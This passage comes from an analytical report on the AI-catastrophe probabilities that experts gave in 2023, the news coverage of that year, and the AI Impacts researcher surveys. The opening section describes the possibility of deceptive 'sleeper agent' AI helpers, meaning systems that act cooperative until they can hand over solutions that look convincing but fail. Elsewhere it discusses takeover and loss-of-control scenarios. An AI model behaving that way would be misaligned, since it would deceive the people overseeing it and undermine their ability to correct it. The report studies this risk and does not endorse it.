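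Alexander's own estimate, "if you force me", was around 33 per cent. His reasoning depends on which of two kinds of AI arrives first. One could invent, in secret and against human opposition, a weapon that kills everyone. The other would be about as clever as a great scientist, still cooperative enough to do useful work, and able to run in millions of copies with all the help people can give it. He expected the cooperative systems to come first, and thought they could work out how to control the dangerous one or defend against its weapons. Pessimists reply that some of those helpers may be sleeper agents. A system that training had left with the wrong goal, and that was clever enough to realise people would correct it, would behave perfectly until it no longer had to. Such helpers would give people a solution that looked convincing but did not work.

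How much weight this deserves depends on questions nobody could answer in March 2023, such as whether AI systems become single-minded gradually or all at once, and whether people can check a solution they could not have found themselves. Alexander discussed six such questions and admitted that his estimate went back and forth more than he could justify.

Alexander's post cites Bing's chatbot as a reason to worry slightly less about one part of the calculation. He was not very hopeful that people would react sensibly to an AI caught deceiving them, but he had become a little more hopeful after seeing how alarmed they were by Bing's comparatively mild misbehaviour. Techdirt describes the same event as the start of the year's panic.

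### Christiano's several questions

Paul Christiano formerly led OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to try to do what people want. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose staff tested GPT-4 before its release. He therefore had better access to AI models than almost anyone else who gave a probability in 2023.

Paul Christiano gave his probabilities on a Bankless podcast episode dated 22 April, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), which has a chapter called "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" starting after nine minutes. He said there was perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died, and that, overall, the chance of doom shortly after AI reached human level might be more like 50-50. Bove (2023) reported the figures for Fortune on 3 May, in *OpenAI’s former top safety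 researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*.

Christiano recorded the podcast at least nine days before the New York Times ran its Hinton story, so he was not following Hinton's lead. Readers could easily have supposed he was, because Bove's article came out two days after that story and quoted Hinton's warning from it.

The two podcast figures look inconsistent because they refer to different events. Listeners misinterpreted them, so Christiano published a clarifying breakdown within days. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduced its text on 7 May.

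| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% by systems that people build, 7% by later systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within the same ten years | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

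Christiano used "powerful" AI to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. His 46 per cent corresponds to the "50-50" he gave on the podcast, and his 11 per cent is at the low end of his "10 to 20". In about half of the takeovers he imagined, most people were still alive ten years later. He gave the figures of 11, 20, 22 and 46 per cent on the same day, and which one is his p(doom) depends on the definition of doom.

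In the 2023 forum thread *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Matthew Barnett wrote on 26 June that his p(doom) was in single digits if doom meant that AI suddenly took over and quickly killed everyone. It was higher if doom included human extinction or loss of power from any cause.

Christiano's figures also assume that people will do their best to prevent disaster. He added in discussion that his 15 per cent figure would be more like 50 if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore differ by a factor of three if only one of them counts on a reasonable response from governments and companies.

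His time span is also unusual because it starts when someone builds powerful AI, not in 2023. In December 2021 he told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that AI that made most human work much faster had about a 25 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and about a 50 per cent chance within 40. If he still thought so in 2023, and if that AI roughly matches the "powerful" kind, his chance of a spoiled future by the early 2040s would be no more than about 12 per cent, a quarter of 46. If a newspaper printed "46 per cent" beside another expert's figure for the next 20 years, the difference in time spans alone would make his figure about four times too high.

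Christiano was more open than most about how imprecise his numbers were. He asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He recommended that nobody defer to the 15 per cent, the only figure closely related to his job. If other people's estimates vary this much, a rise from 33 to 50 per cent between two interviews is not evidence that the speaker learned anything new in between.

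He is the only speaker in the table with a clear earlier record. In 2021 he told Filan that failure to align AI would make the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. That figure is the chance of failure multiplied by the share of humanity's potential that failure would destroy, so it differs from a probability of takeover. He put that share at close to 100 per cent if alignment went as badly as possible. If the usual failure destroyed 90 per cent, an expected loss of 10 to 20 per cent would imply a chance of failure of about 11 to 22 per cent. His 2023 figure of 22 per cent is at the top of that range.

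Alexander's list gives Christiano's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent on 13 March, the day before GPT-4's release, and Christiano repeated that range on the Bankless podcast 40 days later. His estimate changed little, if at all, between 2021 and April 2023, although ChatGPT was released and his own organisation tested GPT-4 during that time. He may have expected models about this good. GPT-4's poor performance in those tests could also have offset any alarm caused by its exam results.

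### Bengio's 20 per cent

Bengio gave his number in July, later than the others and after he had signed both open letters. He told the ABC programme Background Briefing, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." The programme was about p(doom), so somebody almost certainly asked him for a number. The quotation comes from *P(Doom)*, a prediction market page where people bet on the next figure he will give.

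Bengio had worked out the 20 per cent figure from several inputs, including a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50 per cent chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity. Multiplying these gives more than 25 per cent, so something else must have lowered the total. He may have allowed for defences working or an attack falling short of catastrophe, or he may just have rounded. Some online lists cite the same interview but give his p(doom) as 50 per cent. Their compilers seem to have copied one of the inputs instead of the result.

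Until then he had avoided giving a probability. In the spring he told WNYC Studios that there was a "non-negligible risk" of the technology disrupting democracies, and that later advances could lead to a loss of control. On 1 June, two days after the extinction statement, he warned on Democracy Now! that a small organisation with extreme beliefs could cause a catastrophe. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published on 24 June, Bengio (2023) argued that people should take even a small probability of catastrophe seriously because the harm could be so large.

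Most people would not call one in five a small probability. It is much more natural to think he was making a general argument in June, one that would hold for a small probability as well as a large one, than to think his estimate rose within three weeks, which nothing else he said suggests. The adjectives a speaker uses before anyone asks for a number are therefore weak evidence of the speaker's private estimate.

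### The podcast numbers of late 2023

Five more figures from the second half of the year appear in almost every list of p(doom)s.

| Speaker | Role at the time | When | Number | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmett Shear | Co-founder of the streaming site Twitch | Mid-2023 | 5–50% | Podcast interview |
| Jan Leike | Joint head of an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI | August | 10–90% | Podcast interview |
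| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | October | 10–25% | Podcast interview |
| Lina Khan | Chair of the US Federal Trade Commission | November | About 15% | Podcast interview |
| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | By November | About 10% | Unclear |

These entries are weaker than the ones in the first table. List-makers usually copy the number without the question, the event or the time span, and Christiano's case shows how much this leaves out. Leike's range excludes only near-certainty in either direction, so it is barely a forecast. Shear gave his range in the middle of the year, but most people learned of it only in November, when OpenAI's board made him interim chief executive for a few days and journalists went back through his old interviews.

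Six of the nine speakers in the two tables gave their number to an interviewer: Christiano, Bengio, Shear, Leike, Amodei and Khan. Aaronson gave his in reply to another blogger. Alexander chose to write his essay, but presented the figure as one he had been pressed to give. It is unclear what prompted Buterin.

Podcast guests gave these numbers because hosts asked for them, so the dates mostly reflect when hosts became interested in the subject. Christiano would presumably have said much the same in January if Bankless had invited him then. In 2021, television and radio hosts rarely asked guests for a p(doom), however worried the guests were.

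People who think the risk is tiny are also less likely to appear in a collection of percentages. Alexander said that the usual online argument is between someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero and someone who puts it at any other number, and those who say zero seldom give a precise figure. Bove quotes LeCun as calling one scenario, in which AI develops uncontrollable abilities overnight, "utterly impossible". That claim is as strong as any in the tables, but it would be left out because it has no number.

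### Warnings that carried no number

Hinton's warnings, among the best known of 2023, are missing from the tables because he gave no figure, either to CBS in March or to the New York Times when he left Google. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes him as putting the risk at "more than 50 percent", the figure now most often attached to him. It dates the remark to 2024, so it would be a mistake to read that figure into his statements from spring 2023.

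Neither open letter contains a probability. Altman gave none in the Senate, and neither did Hofstadter in his June podcast. The people who did most to bring the subject into the news therefore generally gave no probability. Except for Bengio and Khan, the people who did give one already belonged to a circle of bloggers, forecasters and AI developers in which stating one's probability was normal.

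### Estimates from before ChatGPT

That habit was older than ChatGPT. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, listing six conditions that would all have to hold for AI systems to seek power against people's wishes and cause an existential catastrophe. The first is that someone can build systems capable enough to do it, and the last is that the resulting loss of human power would count as a catastrophe. He estimated the chance of each condition, given the ones before it, and multiplied them to get about 5 per cent by 2070, an estimate he described as subjective and highly unstable.

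In May 2022 Carlsmith announced that he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The event and end date were unchanged, so this was a proper revision. He announced it six months before ChatGPT's release and ten months before GPT-4's, when GPT-4's outside testers had not yet been recruited and neither open letter existed. None of the anchor events of 2023 could have prompted it.

Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic, and had said so in print well before the chatbots came out. On 1 April 2022 he published a post arguing that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with a little more dignity. Readers could have taken it as a joke because of the date, but few did. Aaronson borrowed the device a year later, when he told anyone who disliked his own post to treat it as an April Fool. Google announced PaLM three days after Yudkowsky's post. In June 2022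 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone.

In March 2023 Alexander put Yudkowsky at more than 90 per cent, summarising a view Yudkowsky had held for some time. The gap between that number and Christiano's comes largely from a disagreement about speed that both men had stated years earlier. Filan asked Christiano in 2021 how long it would take to go from AI that doubled human productivity to AI that made human workers obsolete. Christiano's best guess was one to five years, and he thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance of its taking only a month. A month would leave no time to learn from mistakes or to develop the cooperative systems that Alexander was counting on. Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 was capable enough to settle the disagreement, so it is not surprising that neither man's number changed much when they came out.

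### First numbers and revised numbers

A speaker who gives a number for the first time has not necessarily changed their mind. When Khan said 15 per cent in November, her estimate might have risen from 1 per cent a year before or fallen from 30, or she might not have thought about it before. Only an earlier number from the same person, about the same event and over a similar time span, would show which.

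Of the nine speakers in the two tables, only Christiano is known to have published an earlier number. His earlier figures are the 2021 estimate, which measured something else, and the 10 to 20 per cent in Alexander's list, which he then repeated. Aaronson's 0.02 from February does not count because it was not a forecast. Alexander, Bengio, Shear, Leike, Amodei, Khan and Buterin seem to have been giving a number for the first time, though an earlier figure may turn up in an old podcast. The only clear revision by anyone discussed here is Carlsmith's, from 2022, and none of the nine speakers demonstrably revised an estimate.

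Bengio's risk estimate, however, almost certainly rose in 2023, since he has described how unthreatened he used to feel, and the structure of his estimate suggests how it happened. Suppose that in 2021 he had given human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, in keeping with his old view that it was decades to centuries away, and had already thought the chance of catastrophe would be about even if it came. His p(doom) for the decade would have been 2.5 per cent. Raising the chance of arrival to 50 per cent would increase his p(doom) tenfold, to 25 per cent, even if his view of how dangerous such a machine would be stayed the same.

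In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when machines would match people's broad mental abilities. If he was right about LeCun, all three had shortened their timelines, but this did not change LeCun's view that the danger was absurd. LeCun rejected the idea that such machines would be likely to turn on people, or that anyone could turn them on humanity at scale. The revisions on record from 2023 are shortened timelines like these. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter had all stated their earlier timelines precisely enough for the change to be visible, but none of them had stated the chance of catastrophe that precisely.

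## How news coverage rose, and whether it led or followed the statements

Six of the nine people who put a number on the risk in 2023 gave it to an interviewer, and Hinton said extinction was "not inconceivable" in answer to a reporter, so it matters when reporters began to ask. If the press took up AI catastrophe first, its questions may have drawn out views that people would otherwise have kept to themselves, but if eminent people spoke first, the press was mostly reporting what they said.

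Several research groups have counted news articles from these months, but they counted three different things: articles about AI, articles about AI risk, and articles about human extinction. An article about a bank's new chatbot is only about AI, while one about criminals using a chatbot to write scam emails is also about AI risk. A newspaper could print ten times as many of both without mentioning extinction.

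### Stories about AI

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Half of the period they covered came before ChatGPT's release and half after it, with six months on each side. The sites published an average of 132 of these articles a month before the release and 842 a month afterwards, a little more than a sixfold rise. (The abstract says tenfold, which the averages do not support.)

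The team found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true rise may be smaller. They also left out paywalled sites, including the New York Times, which published Roose's Bing story, Metz's article on Hinton and Roose's report on the extinction statement. The sample therefore contains only other outlets' versions of three of the year's main AI stories.

An average over six months can't show when the rise began. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, tracked ChatGPT coverage over time in *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in CJR. Online news sites noticed the chatbot early, but their coverage grew strongly only in January and February 2023, about two months after its release. Karanouh's headline counts, which more than tripled between December and February, fit that pattern. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had around 100 million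 monthly users by January, so the press seems to have been catching up with public interest.

The early coverage was largely about business. The Tow Center links the rise to BuzzFeed's plan to use ChatGPT for its content, Microsoft's new Bing and Google's announcement of a rival chatbot, Bard. Around the same time, television stations began to run stories about chatbots nearly every day, and the business channel CNBC ran the most.

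### Stories about danger, and about extinction

To see whether the language had also changed, Ryazanov and his co-authors ran every sentence that mentioned AI through a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. It applied at least one danger-related label in 37.7 per cent of articles before ChatGPT's release and 44.8 per cent afterwards. If those shares applied evenly to the monthly averages, the sites published about 50 such articles a month before the release and about 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, the later figure would still have been about 317, so most of the growth in these articles came from the growth in AI coverage of every kind.

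Some kinds of language changed more. Labels for warnings tripled as a share of the total. Two people also separately read 200 danger-related sentences picked at random from each half of the period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Specific misuses such as fraud explained much of the increase. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28 per cent of the sentences by one reader's count and 30.5 per cent by the other's. This category is the study's closest measure of extinction stories, but it is a loose one because it also includes sentences that simply call AI dangerous.

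In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) separated risk stories from other AI stories. They started with 31,252 articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o selected 20,935 as describing some effect of AI on people or society, good or bad. They then extracted the harmful effects and sorted them by type. The study compares countries and political leanings, so it gives no timeline for 2023.

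Extinction makes up only a small part of the risk coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that European and Middle Eastern outlets stressed existential threats more than outlets elsewhere did, but even in those regions they made up only 9.0 per cent of risk coverage. The share may have been higher in a week dominated by an open letter.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers, not news reports. They found 318 pieces published between 2000 and 25 October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Thirty-one dealt with short-term risks, meaning concrete problems such as racial bias in the facial recognition that police use. Eleven dealt with long-term risks, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence, and 32 made no argument about risk. The number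 of pieces rose from January 2023, most sharply for short-term risks and only modestly for long-term ones. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, and no computer scientist wrote any.

The longest record of news coverage of AI extinction risk comes from Nerlich (2023), *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. On 8 June 2023, she searched the newspaper archive Nexis for articles that combined the phrase "existential risk" with AI, and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. She dates the upturn to around 2017 in the text, but to after 2018 in the description of her graph. Either way, it began years before ChatGPT. The British press had been quoting Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and the astronomer Martin Rees on the subject for much of the previous decade.

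Nerlich's search for "existential risk" probably missed some of the most relevant articles. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Hendrycks told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that the Center for AI Safety had avoided the phrase in its May statement because it "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people". The statement refers to the "risk of extinction" instead, so her search would not have found articles that quoted it without also using "existential risk".

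None of these studies counts extinction stories by week or month. Only *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives weekly figures for any kind of AI story.

| Source | What it counts | How it divides time | Last date covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | AI stories, and danger language within them | Before and after ChatGPT's release | 31 May 2023 |
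| CJR | ChatGPT stories, online and on television | Chart over time, with the rise dated to January and February | Spring 2023 |
| Xian and colleagues | Stories that name language models, by topic | Weekly | 18 November 2023 |
| Allaham and colleagues | Stories about harmful effects of AI | Compares countries, not dates | October 2024 |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion pieces, by type of risk | Running total | 25 October 2023 |
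| Nerlich | Stories with "existential risk" and AI | Timeline from 2005 | 8 June 2023 |

### Four events on the weekly count

Xian's team gathered 24,827 English-language articles and sorted them into ten topics, none of which is extinction. Stories about the two open letters would probably fall under "regulation and security", with stories about phishing attacks and the European Union's AI law. The collection also contains more than 3,000 items from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute company press releases, so it is partly a record of what companies announced. Only 128 of the articles are from the New York Times.

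The paper dates the peak in stories about corporate technology to the weeks of 12 and 19 February, and the peak in stories about regulation and security to the week of 7 May. It links the February peak to the announcements of Bard on 6 February and Bing on 7 February, and the May peak to a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May. The paper identifies each week by a Sunday, which is probably the last day of the week, since all three events then fall within the peak weeks.

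If the Sundays are the last days of their weeks, corporate stories peaked in the week of the Bing chatbot's launch and the week after it. Roose's story came in the second week. (Aaronson, writing by 22 February, placed the conversation in the previous week.) Coverage of ChatGPT had been growing since January, before both the launch and Roose's story. If the Sundays are the first days of their weeks instead, Roose's story falls in the first peak week and might have contributed more to the peak. But the topic that peaked was corporate technology, which fits two product launches better than a columnist's unsettling conversation.

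The *pause letter* reached the press on 29 March, more than five weeks after the February peak, so AI coverage had risen well before it and the public had been reading about chatbots for two months. Xian's team names no peak for the letter, but the three weeks it lists are only examples, so there may have been a smaller one. No series shows whether stories about extinction increased before or after the letter, though some appeared before it. On 18 February, the Swedish newspaper Göteborgs-Posten ran an opinion piece that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and treated ChatGPT as a small step away from a threat to humanity's existence.

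The Hinton story appeared on Monday 1 May, and the White House meeting took place that Thursday. Both fell in the week when regulation stories peaked, or in the week before if the Sunday dates in the data mark the start of each week. Hinton had given the interview in late April, before the peak, but the weekly count can't separate the effect of his story from that of the meeting. Xian's paper attributes the peak to the meeting and does not mention Hinton in connection with it. Nerlich, who read the British newspapers, starts her account of 2023 with Hinton and leaves the meeting out.

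When the extinction statement came out on 30 May, regulation stories had peaked more than three weeks earlier and Altman had testified to the Senate. Coverage of AI's dangers had grown before the statement, which is part of the reason it found a ready audience. Ryazanov's sample ends the next day. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a dissertation on how British newspapers portrayed AI as an existential risk, stops on the day itself, so neither study can show what followed. Nerlich writes that the subject had become a major talking point by the end of May and that the statement caused a further stir. Extinction stories probably rose both before and after the statement, but the only evidence for the later rise is her impression of the newspapers.

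### The headline competition

Weiss-Blatt gives the press a more active role in her Techdirt account, in which Roose's story set off a contest for alarming headlines. Before that story, she writes, journalists debated copyright in AI-generated images and students cheating with ChatGPT. She takes the mechanism from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, which described media panics as "a game of one-upmanship". A frightening story attracts readers, rival editors look for something more frightening, and experts with the darkest views get more calls, even if no new facts emerge. In her telling, the competition peaked with Time's 12 June cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY".

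Some evidence suggests that fear attracted readers, including examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Microsoft's chief technology officer called Roose's article one of the most-read in the New York Times's history. A Guardian writer said in a since-deleted tweet that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best cases. A Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" was, according to its writer, the most-read story on the newspaper's site that day. Each claim comes from someone with a reason to make it, but all three suggest that alarming stories drew readers. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, told the Tow Center that shrinking newsrooms and the need for search traffic helped to explain the "breathless" coverage.

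The dates fit only part of this account. Coverage was growing in January, before Roose's conversation, and business stories were driving it. This doesn't contradict Weiss-Blatt if the claim is only that the tone changed in February. Showing that would require measuring how alarming headlines were each week, which the available studies don't do. Horváthová cites an analysis by Roe and Perkins of British headlines from the first five months of 2023, in which "impending danger" was the most common theme, with 248 headlines or 37 per cent. A single figure for five months can't show whether headlines became more alarming during that period.

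Whole articles were much calmer than those headlines. A sentiment program rated 66 per cent of the articles in Xian's collection as neutral and 28 per cent as positive, which leaves about 6 per cent negative. The collection includes press releases, which make it more positive than newspaper coverage would be, and the program misclassifies about one text in four on a standard test. Even so, the contrast is what Weiss-Blatt's mechanism would produce if editors put frightening headlines on fairly ordinary articles.

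If the panic had fed on itself, coverage should also have kept growing in weeks without major events. The peaks Xian's team identified fall on product launches and a government meeting, which suggests that events drove coverage. But the team looked for events after finding the peaks, and nearly every week that spring had one that fit. Time's cover is dated 13 days after more than 350 people signed a statement about extinction, so its editors could have got the idea from the statement rather than from a rival's headline.

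CBS broadcast its interview with Hinton before most people knew about the pause letter. Weiss-Blatt uses the date printed on the letter, which instead puts the letter first, so CBS could appear to have been joining a panic that the letter had helped to start.

The obvious reply to Weiss-Blatt is that reporters were covering real products and quoting real experts. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, told Heaven that the chorus of concern had "gotten too loud to be ignored", though she was no ally of those raising the alarm and thought talk of extinction let people skim over the harm AI was already doing. Ryazanov's language data also support the reply. After ChatGPT's release, sentences about AI more often reported what someone had said and more often mentioned people in charge of companies or governments. Journalists whom Weiss-Blatt interviewed for her own research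 gave further reasons. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said there was no accountability in congratulating a company on its achievements. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said AI's implications were more extreme than social media's, and that the long-term worries grew out of real short-term ones.

That reply explains why there was so much to report, but not why editors chose the parts they did. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, was also a real expert, and he called the extinction debate "an absurd use of our time". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious". The Guardian took the headline of its worst-case piece from Yudkowsky, who said that everyone on Earth "could fall over dead in the same second". He had been saying such things for years, but it was new in 2023 for a national newspaper to use them in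 a headline. Weiss-Blatt's account is most convincing here, since it explains which views reached the public, and when, better than it explains why Hinton or Bengio came to hold theirs.

### One remark, several dates

Article counts are also hard to interpret because one remark can produce many articles. Ryazanov's team retrieved 15,539 articles and discarded 4,827 of them, almost a third, as exact or near-exact copies. Some were duplicates only because the team's searches overlapped, but others were stories that sites had republished with small changes, such as a new headline. In a trial run for her dissertation, Horváthová found that a single event could dominate the headlines for several months.

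Hinton's March interview with CBS, for example, produced several dated items over five weeks. CBS broadcast it, Fox and the University of Toronto reported on it, Aaronson used its phrase "not inconceivable" against LeCun, and CBS recalled it in a story about Hinton's departure from Google. Someone counting these items would see Hinton giving repeated warnings, the last of them after the pause letter, although he gave the interview before it.

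Retelling can also change what someone said. Around 8 June, British newspapers reported a warning by an adviser to Rishi Sunak that AI could become powerful enough within two years to kill many people. In a cartoon that Nerlich describes, a man in a pub says, "They say AI could kill humans within two years". The cartoonist left out the part about AI becoming powerful enough and attributed the warning to an unnamed "they".

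Bengio's case is more serious because the change was in a headline. On 31 May, the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he told the interviewer that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially if they had built a career and an identity around doing good through science. He explains that he was still deciding whether his research fit his values.

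The BBC headline suggested that Bengio had despaired of his work, when he was reconsidering it. Readers already knew a similar story, because the New York Times had reported four weeks earlier that part of Hinton regretted his life's work. The BBC's editors may have had that story in mind, or they may simply have shortened a long answer badly. A chronology built from headlines would record a confession on 31 May that Bengio says he never made, and would not remove it until he published his correction in August.

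## Surveys and forecasts made before and after ChatGPT

Interviews and headlines record the views of people who agreed to speak, on a day a journalist or editor chose. A survey organiser sets the date and asks hundreds or thousands of people the same questions, so the answers do not depend on who felt moved to speak that week. The answers are not published with names, so respondents need no courage to admit that they are worried and get no attention for it. If AI researchers as a group became more afraid between 2022 and 2023, a survey repeated in the same words should show it.

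AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran two such surveys. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was open from 12 June to 3 August 2022, after Google had announced PaLM and about four months before ChatGPT came out. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) took place in October 2023 with nearly identical questions. ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot, GPT-4, both open letters and the news of Hinton's departure came between the two surveys.

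### The same questions fourteen months apart

In 2022 AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. In 2023 it added four more publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, 15 per cent of the people contacted, and finds that the extra venues made no notable difference to opinions.

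The main question about dates concerns *high-level machine intelligence*, the stage at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance within eight years, 50 per cent within 25 and 90 per cent within 60. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

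In both years, AI Impacts also asked about danger in three ways. It asked nearly all respondents how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst of five outcomes. Smaller random groups estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. Other groups estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI.

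| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year when it reaches 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| Extinction or similar from advances in AI | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Extinction or similar from failure to control AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
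| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |

(AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, and it became 2060 after small corrections to the code and data.)

The 50 per cent date moved only one year closer between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, even though researchers who answered in the summer of 2022 could have read about PaLM's results. It then moved 13 years closer in 14 months. Whatever shortened the forecasts therefore reached most researchers after the 2022 survey closed in August.

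The mean and median answers about extinction changed little. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The 2022 groups were small, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed, but given the sample sizes and the spread of answers, a rise of more than about four percentage points in either mean would probably have been visible.

The third measure of danger fell. In 2022, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and in 2023, 38 per cent did. The mean was 9 per cent in both 2016 and 2023, so 2022 looks like the odd year, perhaps because that year's respondents happened to be unusually worried. If they were, their answers about extinction would also have been too high, and concern about extinction could have risen by 2023 even though the figures stayed flat. The opposite error is also possible, since the 2023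 respondents may have been unusually calm.

Researchers can change their forecasts of when AI will arrive without changing their risk estimates, because the extinction questions had no deadline. A researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, whenever it arrives, will answer 5 per cent whether she expects it in 2060 or 2047. Bengio's 20 per cent, by contrast, depended partly on how soon he expected human-level AI. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version limited to the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 14.4 per cent, but there are no 2022 answers to compare them with.

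Nearly all of the rise in support for AI safety research came before ChatGPT's release. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority was 49 per cent in 2016, 69 per cent in the summer of 2022 and 70 per cent in October 2023.

### How much the wording matters

Only questions with the same wording can show a change, because small differences in wording move the answers by more than the events of 2023 did. AI Impacts also asked some people when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which sounds almost the same as asking about every task. The 50 per cent date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, and nobody has fully explained the gap. The gap was larger in 2022, when the date for occupations was 2164, and forecasts moved earlier under both wordings.

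The question format also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a given probability, and the others gave the probability for a given year. In 2023 the first group put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the format probably did not cause the shift.

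In 2022, the median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction through AI in general. This is inconsistent, because the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions, or that people find a specific story more believable than a vague one. The same gap appeared in 2023 with several times as many respondents, which makes chance a poor explanation. Naming a mechanism seems to raise the number people give, so a podcast host who describes a machine escaping control before asking for a p(doom) may get a higher answer than one who simply asks.

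Grace and her colleagues cite a more extreme case from a study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events and their odds. Grace's team thinks a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree, though their quantitative training may protect them.

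### Worry before the warnings

The 2022 survey is a partial check on Hendrycks's and Tegmark's claim that many researchers had been worried in private. That summer, almost half of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, while a quarter put it at zero. Months before ChatGPT, many published researchers were evidently willing to give catastrophe a substantial probability when surveyed without their names attached to their answers. For the typical researcher, the warnings of 2023 probably brought out an existing estimate, which did not grow along with the number of warnings.

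Answering a survey does not commit a respondent to much, however. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55 per cent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Many researchers apparently thought both that extinction was possible and that most of the alarm about it was ill-informed. This may explain why more of them did not sign the statements, despite a median estimate of 5 per cent.

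A change of mind among a few eminent researchers would also not show up in an average. If 2 per cent of researchers had raised their estimate from 5 to 50 per cent in the spring of 2023 and everyone else's had stayed the same, the mean would have risen by 0.9 points, too little to detect in samples of this size. Hinton and Bengio could have changed their minds as much as they say, and so could every researcher who signed the extinction statement, without a detectable change in the survey results.

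The press also cited the 2022 survey in 2023. AI Impacts kept a list of notable places that had cited it, last updated on 26 May 2023, four days before the extinction statement. Nine of the ten entries are press pieces from 2023: five from the New York Times, including two by the columnist Ezra Klein, and one each from the Economist, Vox, Politico and Bloomberg. Answers that researchers had given privately in the summer of 2022 reached newspaper readers in the months when the two letters were collecting signatures. A scientist unsure whether it was respectable to sign could have read that many of her colleagues had put the risk at 10 per cent or higher.

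### The survey of December 2024

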